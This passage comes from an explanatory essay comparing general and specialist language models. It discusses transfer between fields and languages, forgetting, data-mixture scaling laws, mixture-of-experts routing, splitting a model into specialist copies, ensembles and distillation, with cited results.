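A model can avoid these errors by admitting that it doesn't know, although this doesn't increase how much it knows. Kalai and colleagues blame many current errors on tests that give no credit for admitting ignorance, because such tests encourage developers to train models that guess.

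### Keeping knowledge outside the network

Retrieval, in which a search tool fetches relevant documents for each question, avoids much of this. Smith and colleagues recommend it for topics too rare for a model to recall. A single document can be enough, whereas training might need to repeat the fact a hundred times, and the document collection can be far larger than the model. Users can add last week's court ruling without any training, and a hospital can keep its records on its own computers and decide who may search them.

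Another approach keeps rare knowledge in parameters but loads only a few of them at a time. In *Pretraining with Hierarchical Memories*, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) combined a model of 160 million parameters with a memory bank of 4.6 billion parameters. For each input, the system fetched a relevant block of 18 million parameters from the bank and added it to the model. The combination did about as well as an ordinary model with more than twice as many parameters. The small model held common knowledge and general reasoning, while the bank held rarer knowledge.

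A memory bank of this kind lets a model use a large store of knowledge with less computation, but doesn't necessarily make the store easier to fill. Its contents are still parameters, which somebody has to train on text and update when the facts change. Retrieval makes adding and updating knowledge easier, though it gives the model more to read and depends on finding the right document.

Neither method helps with knowledge that nobody has recorded, and both leave the model with a lot to learn. Suppose a doctor describes a patient's symptoms without naming the rare disease that causes them. A model that hasn't learned about the disease may search only for common diseases. Even if it finds the right paper, it must have learned enough medicine to understand the terms, notice how the patient differs from those in the study, and decide what to do when another paper contradicts it.

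Work that combines fields is harder still, because a model won't search for a connection that nothing has suggested to it. A chemist who has read some patent law may notice that an old experiment threatens a new patent, but other chemists would have no reason to check. We don't know how much background a model needs for this, but it is certainly less than all the facts in each field. So for a general model with a good search tool, the number of facts that fit in its parameters matters less than whether it can learn the basic concepts and methods of many fields without losing others.

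## Do different fields help or hinder one another in training?

Learning a new field can make a network better at the old ones, through the skills they share, or worse, because all the fields have to fit into the same parameters.

Fields can compete even in a network with plenty of room, because training adjusts all the parameters at once. For each field, the gradient g is a list of numbers showing how quickly the loss in that field would rise if each parameter increased. When a batch contains text from two fields, the algorithm adds the two gradients and moves the parameters a small step s in the opposite direction. The loss in the first field then changes by roughly

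−s × (|g₁|² + g₁ · g₂).

The first term is the network's progress on the first field from that field's own text, and the second is the effect of the other field's text. The other field helps if the two gradients point in similar directions and hinders if they point in opposing directions. If the second term is negative and larger in magnitude than the first, the step makes the network worse at the first field.

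If the gradients of unrelated fields pointed in random directions, they would be almost at right angles to each other in a large network, and the second term would be close to zero. Unrelated fields might therefore interfere less in larger networks. Real gradients aren't random, though, so experiments may find otherwise.

### What is pretraining worth to a new field?

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured transfer by asking how much data from the target field it could replace. They pretrained networks on English text and fine-tuned them on code in the programming language Python. They also trained networks of the same size on Python alone, and worked out how much more Python these needed to reach the same loss. This additional amount is the effective data transferred,

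D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β,

where D_F is the number of characters of Python in the fine-tuning data and N is the number of parameters, leaving out those that represent the vocabulary and word positions. For transfer from English to Python, the constants were k = 19,000, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38.

For a network with 40 million parameters, the formula gives the following.

| Python for fine-tuning (characters) | Value of pretraining (characters of Python) | Value ÷ Python available |
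|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 140 million | 470 |
| 3 million | 220 million | 72 |
| 30 million | 330 million | 11 |
| 300 million | 490 million | 1.6 |
| 3 billion | 750 million | 0.25 |

The two amounts are equal at about 550 million characters, and beyond that pretraining matters less and less. A network ten times as large gets 2.4 times as much from the same pretraining, so the amounts are equal at about 1.6 billion characters. The formula is approximate. In the first case in the table, Hernandez and colleagues measured a ratio of about 1,000.

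It also fits only when Python is scarce, which Hernandez and colleagues define as less than a tenth of what a network needs to come within about 1% of its best possible loss. With plentiful Python, small pretrained networks ended up worse than networks trained only on Python, and even 100 times the amount needed to reach that 1% threshold didn't close the gap. They call this ossification, because pretraining seemed to leave the parameters unable to adapt fully. They hadn't tuned their training settings for code, and they thought large networks might behave differently.

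Pretraining helps more when the data comes from fields related to the target. When code in other programming languages replaced half of the pretraining text, pretraining was worth about four times as much to the 40-million-parameter network with 300,000 characters of Python. The researchers had expected a bigger gain, and concluded that training on the target field itself is best where possible. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) uses the term "transfer gap" for the shortfall that would remain even with unlimited pretraining data. When the gap is large, performance depends mostly on how much good data is available in the target field.

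### Adding languages

A general model has to combine hundreds of fields, not just a pair such as English and Python. The best measurements of how adding fields affects a model come from languages, because developers can add them one at a time and test each in the same way. In 2019, Alexis Conneau and others described what researchers now call the curse of multilinguality, in which adding languages to a network of limited size makes it worse at each of them.

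Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, studied this in 774 training runs, using networks with 10 million to 8 billion parameters and text in more than 400 languages. For a network trained on equal amounts of text in K languages, they fitted

L = E + A × K^φ / N^a + B × K^ψ / D^b,

where L is the loss in one language and D is the number of training tokens in that language. With K = 1, this is the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues. The exponent φ was 0.11, so the loss from limited size rises as languages compete for parameters. But ψ was −0.04, so the loss from limited text falls slightly, because text in the other languages does some of the work. The formula also has the penalty for adding languages shrinking as the network grows, as the argument from gradients suggested. More text reduces the penalty too, but less effectively.

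In a later summary, also titled *ATLAS*, Longpre and Ebrahimi (2026) worked out what a developer needs in order to double the number of languages without getting worse at any of them. The model has to be 1.18 times as large and the total text 1.66 times as long, so each language needs only 83% as much text as before. Training computation rises by a factor of

1.18 × 1.66 ≈ 1.96,

which is about what it would cost to train a second model of the original size on the new languages. Each additional language therefore costs roughly as much as the last, and returns to breadth barely diminish in this case. The two effects cancel so nearly that a small error in either exponent could turn the slight saving into a slight penalty. A dense model that is 18% larger also costs about 18% more to run on every token, including tokens in the original languages.

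The results for pairs of languages look less favourable. Longpre and colleagues trained networks with 2 billion parameters on two languages in equal parts, and counted the tokens each needed to match a network trained on 42 billion tokens of one language. A pair scored zero if the bilingual network needed exactly twice as many tokens, meaning the second language neither helped nor hindered, and below zero if it needed more. Pairs with the same script averaged −0.23 and pairs with different scripts −0.39, which suggests that interference was more common than transfer. These scores combine competition for parameters with any benefit from the other language's text, whereas the formula separates the two effects, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. The researchers measured only 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest.

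English was among the five most helpful training partners for 19 of 30 languages, but help often went only one way. Across all pairs, how much one language helped another barely predicted how much it was helped in return. Sharing a script mattered more than belonging to the same language family, perhaps because networks can reuse tokens and short strings of letters more easily than deeper grammatical similarities.

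*Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models*, by He, Benhaim and colleagues, had proposed a simpler rule, in which the loss in a family of languages depends only on that family's share of the training text, not on which languages make up the rest. If so, distant languages would affect one another only by taking up space in the training text. Longpre and colleagues compared the two approaches on mixtures that neither formula had been fitted to. The simpler rule explained about 70% of the variation in loss, while a version of their own formula with separate terms for the most common other languages explained 82%. Distant languages may well be nearly independent, but a formula that treats them all that way leaves out some real effects between languages.

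Transfer between languages also stops helping eventually. At 2 billion parameters, a multilingual model fine-tuned on one language did better at first, but a model trained from scratch on that language overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Few specialised fields have that much text, so general pretraining probably helps in most of them.

Languages are an imperfect guide to fields, because texts in different languages share much of their subject matter. A network that learns a new field in a language it already knows needs little new grammar or everyday vocabulary, but it has to store more new facts than it would for a new language. If a new field takes up more capacity than a new language, the model would have to grow by more than 18% each time the number of fields doubles.

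### Training after pretraining

After pretraining, developers often train a model intensively on mathematics and programming, because software can check the answers. Whether this improves the model's performance in other fields depends partly on whether developers use reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce worked examples.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the two training methods on the same mathematics problems. They started with Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters. They trained one copy to imitate correct solutions written by a larger model, and rewarded another whenever its own final answer was right. They then tested both on mathematics, on other reasoning (science, programming, planning and medicine), and on tasks that need little reasoning, such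 as following instructions or answering questions in a conversation. The average scores, in per cent, were as follows.

| Tests | Before | Imitating solutions | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

The paper gives an average of 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but its four scores average 51.0. Both methods improved other reasoning overall, although imitation lowered the programming score from 29.7 to 21.9. On the last group of tests, imitation lowered scores severely, while reinforcement learning did not lower them on average. A survey of more than 20 existing models found a similar difference between the methods, but those models also differed in many other ways.

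Some of these changes probably reflect how the models format their answers. The imitating model scored 2.3% on HaluEval, which asks whether a text contains invented information. Guessing yes or no at random would score far higher, so the model had probably stopped answering in the expected form rather than lost the knowledge. The original model hadn't been trained to follow instructions, so some of the gains from reinforcement learning may also come from learning to present answers properly.

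Reinforcement learning may do less damage because it makes some of the model's own answers more likely and others less likely, while imitation pushes the model towards another model's way of writing. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed the probabilities of the model's tokens much less than imitation did. They also measured how far the model's internal representations moved, but this movement explains less than they suggest. On the tests that need little reasoning, the average movement was 36.9 with reinforcement learning and 38.2 with the imitation training in the table, even though the scores were 53.2 and 21.1.

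Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, tested transfer among more fields. They assembled Guru, a collection of 92,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, simulation (predicting what a program does without running it) and table reading. They took 3,000 problems from each field and used reinforcement learning to train copies of two models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, some on a single field and others on all six.

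Models got better at mathematics, programming and science when they trained on other fields, but improved little on tasks involving logic, simulation and tables unless they practised those directly. Cheng and colleagues think the difference comes from pretraining, which had included a great deal of mathematics, code and science. On this view, training in another field mostly helps a model use knowledge it already has. They didn't vary the pretraining text, so this remains a hypothesis, but it would explain why training on other fields raised scores more on easy tests of mathematics and programming than on hard ones.

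Training on all six fields worked about as well in each field as training on that field alone, and sometimes better. This is good evidence that the fields didn't interfere much, since both models trained on the same 3,000 problems from the target field. But the mixed model trained on 18,000 problems across all the fields, so the comparison doesn't show that mixing works better for the same amount of computation. Cheng and colleagues warn that interference could appear with more fields, or more varied ones.

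The difficulty of the training problems also affects transfer. When the 7-billion-parameter model trained mainly on hard mathematics problems instead of a full range of difficulty, its score on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, but its score on HumanEval, a fairly easy programming test, fell from 82.3% to 73.1%. Developers who try to improve a model as much as possible in one field may therefore make it worse in others, without noticing unless they test those fields too.

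### Forgetting and how to prevent it

A developer who fine-tunes a general model for one field usually has little text from that field and trains the model on it many times. Nothing in this training preserves the model's other knowledge, so the parameters can change until the model loses much of it.

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, tested a simple remedy, which is to keep mixing in a little of the original pretraining text. They fine-tuned models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on 12 kinds of text, including court opinions, emails and mathematics exercises. The increase in loss on general text was close to

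A × D_F^β / ((1 + B × p) × N)^α + E,

where D_F is now the number of tokens of text from the new field, p is the share of pretraining text in the mixture, and the other letters except N are constants that differ between fields. Forgetting increases with the amount of new text and decreases with the size of the model. The constant B shows how strongly the old text protects the model.

For mathematics exercises, B is about 9,100 and α is 0.74, so replacing 1% of the fine-tuning text with pretraining text divides the first term by 28. The fitted constants imply that training on 30 million tokens of these exercises would raise the smallest model's loss on general text by about 1.8, or by only 0.12 with the 1% replacement. The largest model's loss would rise by 0.20 without the replacement and by about 0.07 with it. For Wikipedia articles, which resemble much of the pretraining text, the same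 replacement only halves the first term, but training on them causes much less forgetting.

Bethune and colleagues think that small models forget more because they have to divide their capacity between the old and new material, while large ones have room for both. In one run, the remedy took only about 600,000 tokens of old text, and mixing it in hardly affected the model's performance in the new field. When text from the new field was scarce, a little general text even helped, because it kept the model from memorising the examples.

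These experiments covered only small models trained to predict text, so the 1% rule may not hold for much larger models or for models trained to imitate long solutions. They also measured forgetting as an average over general text, which could hide the loss of many rare facts.

### Choosing the mixture

In pretraining, developers have to decide how much of the text each field should get. Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, predict the loss in a target field with

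L = E + 1 / (C₁ × h₁^γ₁ + C₂ × h₂^γ₂ + …) + A/N^a + B/D^b,

where h₁, h₂ and so on are the shares of text from each source, the C values measure how much each source helps the target field, and the γ values determine how quickly its benefit tails off.

As an invented example, suppose the target is chemistry, chemistry text is ten times as useful for it as legal text, and both γ values are 0.5. The best mixture is then about 99% chemistry text. If the other source is biochemistry text and is half as useful as chemistry text, its best share rises to 20%. Shukor and colleagues also expect the best mixture for one field to consist almost entirely of that field's own text when the sources have little in common, but they assume an unlimited supply of new text. When the supply is small, as it was for Python in the first row of the transfer table, text from other fields becomes much more useful.

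A general model needs a compromise, such as the mixture with the lowest average loss across all fields. Shukor and colleagues fitted their formula to models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and used it to choose mixtures for models with 7 billion. All the large models trained on 150 billion tokens. On MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects, a model with the usual mixture scored 25%, no better than guessing, and one with equal shares scored 30%. The mixture with the lowest predicted average loss gave 32%, and one chosen to minimise the loss on a small, high-quality collection outside the training text gave 37%. Poor results from a general model may therefore come from a poor mixture rather than a limit on how many fields it can learn.

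In the formula above, the best mixture stays the same as models grow, because size and mixture appear in separate terms. In a second version, A and B depend on the mixture, so the best mixture can change with model size. This version predicted that larger models trained on text and images should get more plain text, but models trained on the mixtures from the two versions performed about equally well.

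More recent work refines these formulas. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) accounts for the model's capacity. It reports better benchmark scores than earlier methods, with less computation, in mixture-of-experts models with up to 55 billion parameters, of which 1.2 billion are active on each token. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that its mixtures give lower loss than those chosen by several earlier laws, including the simpler formula of Shukor and colleagues. If developers are still finding better mixtures, interference measured with older mixtures probably overstates how much fields must compete.

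### What does each field have to teach for itself?

Reinforcement learning can either make existing abilities more reliable or teach new ones. One way to tell which has happened is to give a model many attempts at each problem and count the problems it solves at least once. On AIME maths problems, a 7-billion-parameter model caught up with its trained version once each had 64 attempts. The original model could already find most of the solutions, and training mainly helped it find them in fewer attempts. Practice in another field can easily bring out an ability that the model already has.

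Zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who lives in which house, gave a different result. Training on Guru, which includes such puzzles, let models of both sizes solve problems that the original models couldn't solve even with many attempts. The smaller model scored 39.4 out of 100. Three other models that started from the same original but trained mostly on mathematics or science scored 1.0 or less. Their practice in careful reasoning hadn't taught them how to do the puzzles.

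The habits that transfer most easily are probably those that many fields use, such as working in steps, checking results and giving answers in the requested form. They help most where pretraining has already supplied the relevant knowledge. A model needs separate practice to learn unfamiliar procedures. It also needs text that states arbitrary facts, such as a court's filing deadline, because it can't learn them from training in other fields such as mathematics. A developer who adds contract law to a general model can expect it to reason about contracts after fairly little extra training, but must still supply the statutes and cases, in the training text or through a search tool.

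## For the same computation, is one model better than several?

Even if adding a new field to a shared network does no harm, a developer might do better by spending the same computation on a separate model for that field. A fair comparison must separate three costs: training, which the developer pays for once; computation on every token that users send or receive; and enough memory to keep all the parameters loaded.

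A dense model uses all its parameters on every token, so the memory it needs and its computation per token rise together. Mixture-of-experts models and sets of specialist models loosen this link by using only some of their parameters, called active parameters, on each token. Their total parameters determine how much memory they need and how much they can store, while their active parameters determine the computation per token, at about two operations per active parameter.

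### How expert routing works

Drexler took his example of a network with thousands of small experts from *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017). In the language models they tested, an expert is a small network, typically with about a million parameters, and sits between layers that process every word. The lower layers turn each word and its context into a list of numbers, x. A router then takes four steps:

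1. It multiplies x by a matrix of learned weights, which gives each expert a score, and adds some random noise.
2. It keeps the k highest scores and ignores all the other experts.
3. It converts the scores it kept into weights that add up to 1, with g_i = e^(s_i) / Σ e^(s_j), where s_i is the score of expert i and the sum runs over the chosen experts.
4. It runs the chosen experts and combines their outputs, y = Σ g_i × E_i(x), where E_i(x) is the output of expert i.

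If the router picks two experts with scores of 2 and 1, for example, their weights are 73% and 27%. Training adjusts the router together with the experts.

Without correction, the router ends up sending almost everything to the same few experts. The experts it picks early get more training and improve, so it picks them even more often. Shazeer and colleagues therefore added a penalty to the loss for dividing the work unevenly among the experts.

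They trained models with between 4 and 4,096 experts on news text, always with 4 experts active, so every model needed about the same computation per word. They measured perplexity, which is e^L for a model with loss L. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain as one choosing among ten equally likely words. The model with 4,096 experts had a perplexity 24% lower than models with the same computation and few parameters, so its loss was about 0.27 lower.

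Current models route tokens in a similar way, but most or all of their layers have their own experts and their own router. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes two such models. The larger, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active on each token. Some experts process every token, and routers choose among the rest. Not counting the work of looking back over earlier text, V4-Pro needs roughly 98 billion operations per token, while a dense model of the same total size would need 3.2 trillion. But all the experts still have to be in memory, and even at 4 bits per parameter they take up about 800 gigabytes.

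Drexler was right that mixture-of-experts networks divide labour, but the experts don't necessarily specialise in fields such as chemistry or law. A router chooses experts separately for each token in each layer, so a single sentence about contract law can pass through many different experts. Shazeer and colleagues found that their experts specialised by syntax and meaning. In the first few layers of V4-Pro, a fixed rule instead picks the experts from the token's identity alone, whatever the text is about.

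### What do more experts improve?

Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) report in *Mixture of Parrots* that adding experts improves a model's memory more than its reasoning. They trained small networks to memorise a phonebook of random names and numbers, and recorded the largest phonebook that each network could recall with more than 90% accuracy. This size depended on the network's total number of parameters, regardless of how many were active. One mixture-of-experts model with 42 million active parameters recalled more than a dense model ten times that size.

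They then trained networks to find the shortest path between two points in a web of 50 connected points. Adding experts barely helped. Accuracy depended on the number of active parameters, and dense networks improved steadily as they got wider.

Jelassi and colleagues explain the difference with a proof about single-layer networks. Some path problems require a layer of a certain width, because the network has to combine information about many connections at once. If a developer divides a fixed number of parameters among 64 experts, each expert can be only an eighth as wide as a dense layer of the same total size. With enough experts, each one is too narrow to solve the problem, and having more of them doesn't make up for the lost width. Memorising is easier to divide, because looking up one phone number doesn't require the others. The proof doesn't limit what real models can do, because they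 have many layers and can write out intermediate steps. But the same pattern appeared when the researchers trained larger networks on ordinary text and mathematics. Mixture-of-experts models matched dense models with the same total parameters on questions about world knowledge, but did worse on common sense and mathematics.

In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) found that too many experts can make reasoning worse. They trained models with 8 to 256 experts per layer on the same 125 billion tokens. More experts always lowered the loss and improved scores on trivia questions, but beyond some number, adding experts lowered scores on school mathematics problems. Neither reinforcement learning nor more computation when answering removed the effect.

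The cause may be too little training text rather than the experts themselves. In these experiments, reasoning was best at about 20 training tokens per parameter, counting all parameters, and the largest models had far fewer. V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens, about 21 per parameter, so it should have avoided the problem if the ratio holds at that size.

When Jelassi and colleagues compared models of equal total size, the dense models had an advantage because they trained on the same amount of text as the mixture-of-experts models but did far more computation on each token. *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (Li, Xuyang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds with equal total parameters, training computation and supply of text. A model that uses a fifth of its parameters on each token can process about five times as many tokens for the same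 computation, so the mixture-of-experts models trained on the same text more than once. The best of them, with about 20% of their parameters active, beat the dense models at both 2 billion and 7 billion parameters.

The advantage of mixture-of-experts models seems to grow with the training budget. In *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), tiny mixture-of-experts models with 10 million active parameters did worse than dense ones after 200 million tokens of training, but better after 4 billion. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) predicts that, at 10²² FLOP, a well-designed mixture-of-experts model would be more than seven times as efficient as a dense one. This prediction comes from a formula fitted to smaller advantages, but its direction agrees with the other studies.

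Mixture-of-experts models remove one reason for avoiding general models, which is the extra computation a larger dense network needs for every question. Developers can add experts without increasing the number of active parameters, so wider coverage takes more memory and training text but little extra computation per token. Reasoning, however, seems to need active parameters. DeepSeek's two models fit this pattern. V4-Flash, with 284 billion parameters and 13 billion active, has less knowledge than V4-Pro but reasons about as well when given longer to think.

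### Splitting one model into sixteen

Everything above concerns single models. *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* (Seto, Ablin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple, compared single models with sets of specialists that used the same training computation. It is probably the closest existing test of Drexler's prediction.

The researchers used an algorithm to choose the fields. They cut a large collection of web text into passages, computed an embedding for each, and had the algorithm sort the passages into 16 clusters of similar size and related content. For split training, they first trained one network on all the text, then made 16 copies and trained each on one cluster. If the shared phase uses D tokens and each copy then trains on D′ more, the total is D + 16 × D′. The researchers compared the copies with a single network trained on that many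 tokens of mixed text.

A router computes each question's embedding and sends the question to the copy with the nearest cluster. The first 32 tokens of a document gave the same cluster as the full document 88% of the time. Only one copy processes the question, so the computation per token is the same as for one network of that size, but the service has to store all 16 copies.

The researchers also wanted to know when to split. Suppose that a network has finished part of its training and the developer can afford δ more tokens, where δ is small. Let G be the amount by which one more token of mixed text lowers the average loss across the fields. Let S be the average amount by which a token of a field's own text lowers the loss in that field. With K fields, the developer has two options:

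- Continuing to train one network lowers the average loss by δ × G.
- Splitting gives each copy δ/K tokens, which lowers the average loss by (δ/K) × S.

Splitting is better when (δ/K) × S is greater than δ × G, or

S > K × G.

With 16 fields, splitting is worthwhile only if a token of a field's own text is more than 16 times as useful to that field as a token of mixed text. About one in 16 tokens of the mixed text already comes from that field, so if text from the other fields had no effect, S would be 16 times G and the developer would be indifferent. Transfer from other fields makes mixed text more useful, which is a reason to wait, while interference reduces its usefulness and favours splitting. To a first approximation, splitting becomes worthwhile when the other fields together begin to hinder more than they help.

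Networks tend to learn the most widely used knowledge first, so the benefits of transfer should easily outweigh interference early in training. Interference should matter more later, as a small network runs out of capacity.

The condition shows whether splitting is worthwhile at all, but not the best moment to do it. A longer shared phase gives all 16 copies a better starting point, which the calculation for one small step ignores. Seto and colleagues therefore fitted a scaling law to hundreds of measurements from networks of different sizes and used it to choose the moment. For a network with N parameters, the predicted loss in one field is

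L = E₀ + P + A / (D′^a + c × D^b) + B / N^k,

P = E_p / ((1 + (N/N_s)^u) × (1 + (D′/D_s)^v)),

where all the letters except N, D, D′, L and P are constants. The third and fourth terms work much like those in the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues. P is a penalty for covering every field with one network of limited size. It disappears as the network gets larger or as it trains on more of the field's own text. This is close to what Drexler had in mind, although the researchers built the penalty into the formula because they expected it, so the good fit doesn't prove that it exists in this form. Fitted to networks with up to 1.3 billion parameters, the formula predicted the loss of networks with 2.7 billion to within 0.012 on average.

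According to the formula, as the training budget grows, the shared phase should use more tokens but a smaller share of the total. A network with 1.3 billion parameters and a budget of about 720 billion tokens should be split into copies after 340 billion. Each copy then trains on about 24 billion tokens of its own.

### Does it matter how different the fields are?

Seto and colleagues first tried splitting a model on phonebooks, which stood in for fields of knowledge and let them control exactly how much two fields had in common. Each phonebook contained 80,000 random names with 22-digit numbers, and the two shared none, half or all of their entries. The researchers trained a network of 12.9 million parameters on both phonebooks for a while, then made two copies and trained each on a different phonebook.

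With identical phonebooks and a limited budget, more shared training was always better, as one would expect, since two copies would only learn the same numbers twice. When the phonebooks shared half their entries or none, average accuracy was highest when shared training took up 20% to 40% of the budget, and it fell towards zero as the shared phase grew beyond that. With twice the budget, networks that split at the start also memorised everything.

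The researchers concluded that one network couldn't hold both phonebooks. But the digits in two separate phonebooks total about 11.7 million bits, or 0.9 bits per parameter, and other small networks have stored more per parameter. Slow learning, as well as limited capacity, may therefore have been part of the problem.

Pairs of clusters from the web text behaved similarly. As the shared phase got longer, loss fell for the two most closely related clusters but mostly rose for unrelated pairs. This supports Drexler's second premise, that some blocks of knowledge depend little on one another, but also suggests that the best way to divide knowledge between models depends on the subject. Biochemistry and organic chemistry might belong in one model even if contract law should have a separate one.

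### How much did splitting help?

The researchers compared 16 copies of the 1.3-billion-parameter network with a single network of that size on five collections of specialised text, all different from the training text. Both setups received the same training computation. The copies had lower perplexity on all five collections, by an average of 9.33%. The gain was largest on court opinions, where perplexity was 4.85 instead of 5.76 (16% lower), and smallest on mathematics exercises (4%). All the text from each collection went to a single copy, so better routing might have increased the gains.

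Split training also improved answers to questions. The averages below cover eight tests, mostly of science, reading and common sense. All five systems used about the same computation for training.

| System | Total parameters | Active parameters | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 1.3 billion | 1.3 billion | 62.3% |
| 16 copies | 21 billion | 1.3 billion | 64.3% |
| One network | 2.7 billion | 2.7 billion | 64.2% |
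| 16 copies | 43 billion | 2.7 billion | 65.6% |
| One network | 6.7 billion | 6.7 billion | 65.1% |

Splitting raised the average by about 1.5 to 2 percentage points at both sizes. In the last two rows, specialists with 2.7 billion active parameters beat a 6.7-billion-parameter general model that uses about two and a half times as much compute per token. The lead is only 0.6 points, however, and each system won four of the eight tests. About two thirds of the lead comes from one reading test, on which the general model did worse than even the smallest network in the table. On MMLU, the best measure of breadth among the eight, the general model scored 38.7% and the specialists 38.5%. It is safer to call the two systems tied, with the specialists using less compute per token.

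The copies did specialise. In a shorter experiment, using only the two copies most suited to MMLU for every test lowered the average score from 61.5% to 59.6%, so doing well across the tests required keeping all the copies.

Among the 1.3-billion-parameter networks, specialists trained separately from the start did much worse than a single general model, with total budgets of 120 to 360 billion tokens. Even with the largest of these budgets, each specialist trained on only about 22 billion tokens and had to learn grammar and everyday vocabulary from them. This is strong evidence against building every specialist from scratch, at least on ordinary budgets.

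But the shared phase isn't always necessary. Networks with 125 million parameters did better than a single general model even when they were trained separately from the start, if the total budget was large enough. With a budget of 200 billion tokens, each of these specialists trained on 12.5 billion, or 100 per parameter, whereas the larger specialists got at most 17 per parameter. When there is enough computation for every network to learn the basics separately, the repetition does little harm.

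The best number of specialists was also uncertain. Seto and colleagues tried 4, 16 and 64 fields. At 1.3 billion parameters, 4 fields worked best after a short shared phase, but 16 did equally well when the shared phase was longer. At 2.7 billion parameters, 64 fields worked slightly better than the others but required storing 64 networks. In Drexler's picture of services as tiles, this would mean the tiles can vary a lot in size without much effect on quality.

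### Would splitting help the largest models?

In the study, specialists had an advantage at equal training computation and equal computation per token, but they also had more parameters in total. Sixteen copies of the 2.7-billion-parameter network have 43 billion parameters between them, more than six times as many as the 6.7-billion-parameter network they narrowly beat. Since recall depends mostly on total parameters, some of the improvement may come simply from the extra parameters.

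Seto and colleagues calculate that at large budgets a general model would need up to 50 times as much text to match the specialists. This figure needs care because it assumes that the general model stays the same size, even though it is already too small. A developer with that much more computation would build a larger one.

A more revealing comparison would be a single mixture-of-experts model with the same total and active parameters as the 16 copies. In a related test, the researchers split a mixture-of-experts model with 3.8 billion parameters, 0.7 billion of them active, but the split version still had 16 times as many parameters in total. Splitting again lowered perplexity in all 16 clusters, but by an average of only 2.2%, and one cluster accounted for more than a third of the improvement. The drop from 9.33% to 2.2% suggests that a mixture-of-experts model already provides much of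 the benefit of splitting while remaining a single model, though the tests differ in several ways and the drop could have other causes.

Size is a further reason for doubt. Larger networks have to train on more tokens before splitting helps, which makes sense if they have more capacity and their fields interfere less. The largest dense network in the study had 6.7 billion parameters, and the largest that the researchers split had 2.7 billion. Leading general models are far larger, and nobody knows how many tokens they would have to train on before splitting helped.

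Developers could still reach the minimum splitting point. For small networks it rises roughly in proportion to size, so whether a model reaches it may depend mainly on the number of training tokens per parameter, and developers often train well beyond the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended. It is also unclear how to count parameters for a mixture-of-experts model. V4-Pro had about 21 training tokens per total parameter, but more than 670 per active parameter. If total parameters are the right count, it might be better to go on training a single model, but if active parameters are, V4-Pro might be long past the point where several models would do better.

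Split training has a practical advantage that the loss doesn't measure. Training one large network requires thousands of processors to exchange results constantly, while the 16 copies never need to communicate after the split, so they can train in different places. The disadvantage is that a copy takes up memory even if it is rarely used.

The study also leaves out work that combines fields, such as the drug patent case, which the router would send to a single copy. If it goes to the chemistry copy, and that copy has got worse at law since the split, the answer might be worse than the general model's, even though the specialists do better on average.

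### Can developers recombine specialists?

Developers can train specialist models separately and then join them into one system, and there are several methods for doing this. In Branch-Train-Merge (2022), they train a seed network, copy it, and train each copy on different text. They can then combine the copies' predictions, or average their parameters to get a single network. Averaging works because the copies start from the same seed and still use corresponding parameters in similar ways. Averaging two networks trained separately from scratch would probably give a network that produces nonsense.

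FlexOlmo (2025) builds a mixture-of-experts model from parts that different groups train at different times. An organisation can train its own expert on private text, contribute the expert instead of the text, and withdraw it later. In this design, an expert can correspond to a field, or at least to one owner's documents. Seto and colleagues point out that earlier methods of these kinds used most of their training computation on the shared model, and that this computation was left out when judging whether specialising was worthwhile.

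An ensemble averages the predictions of several models, so it has to run every one of them on every token. Two networks with a billion parameters each therefore take as much computation as one network with two billion. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) compared ensembles of two or three networks with a single larger network, at equal total parameters or equal training computation. The larger network usually had the lower loss.

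The single model's lead shrank as the models grew. An ensemble has a lower loss than its average member because the members disagree and some of their errors cancel. This gain falls roughly as N^(−0.08) to N^(−0.20) as the models get larger, but the benefit of enlarging a single network falls faster. If both trends continue, ensembles will do better beyond some size, though most of the tests didn't reach it. On specialised material such as chess games and chemical notation, where models disagree more, some ensembles were already ahead.

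The members of these ensembles differed in their random starting points or training recipes, not in their fields, so the comparison says little directly about specialists. But the researchers also measured what happens when the members share part of their training. The share of the ensemble's gain that disappears is approximately

0.857 × (b/T)^0.445,

where b is the length of the shared phase and T the length of the whole training. If the members separate halfway through, the ensemble loses about 63% of the gain. Copies that then train on different fields should diverge more than copies that see the same text in a different order, so the loss for specialists may be smaller. Averaging them has its own problem, since the one copy that knows the chemistry would have to outvote 15 that don't.

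Distillation avoids the extra computation per token. In distillation, a student network learns to imitate one or more teacher networks. DeepSeek used it for the last stage of training V4. The developers started from one pretrained model and trained a separate specialist for each of several fields, such as mathematics, programming and following instructions. They trained each specialist first to imitate good examples from its field, then with reinforcement learning, using rewards designed for that field.

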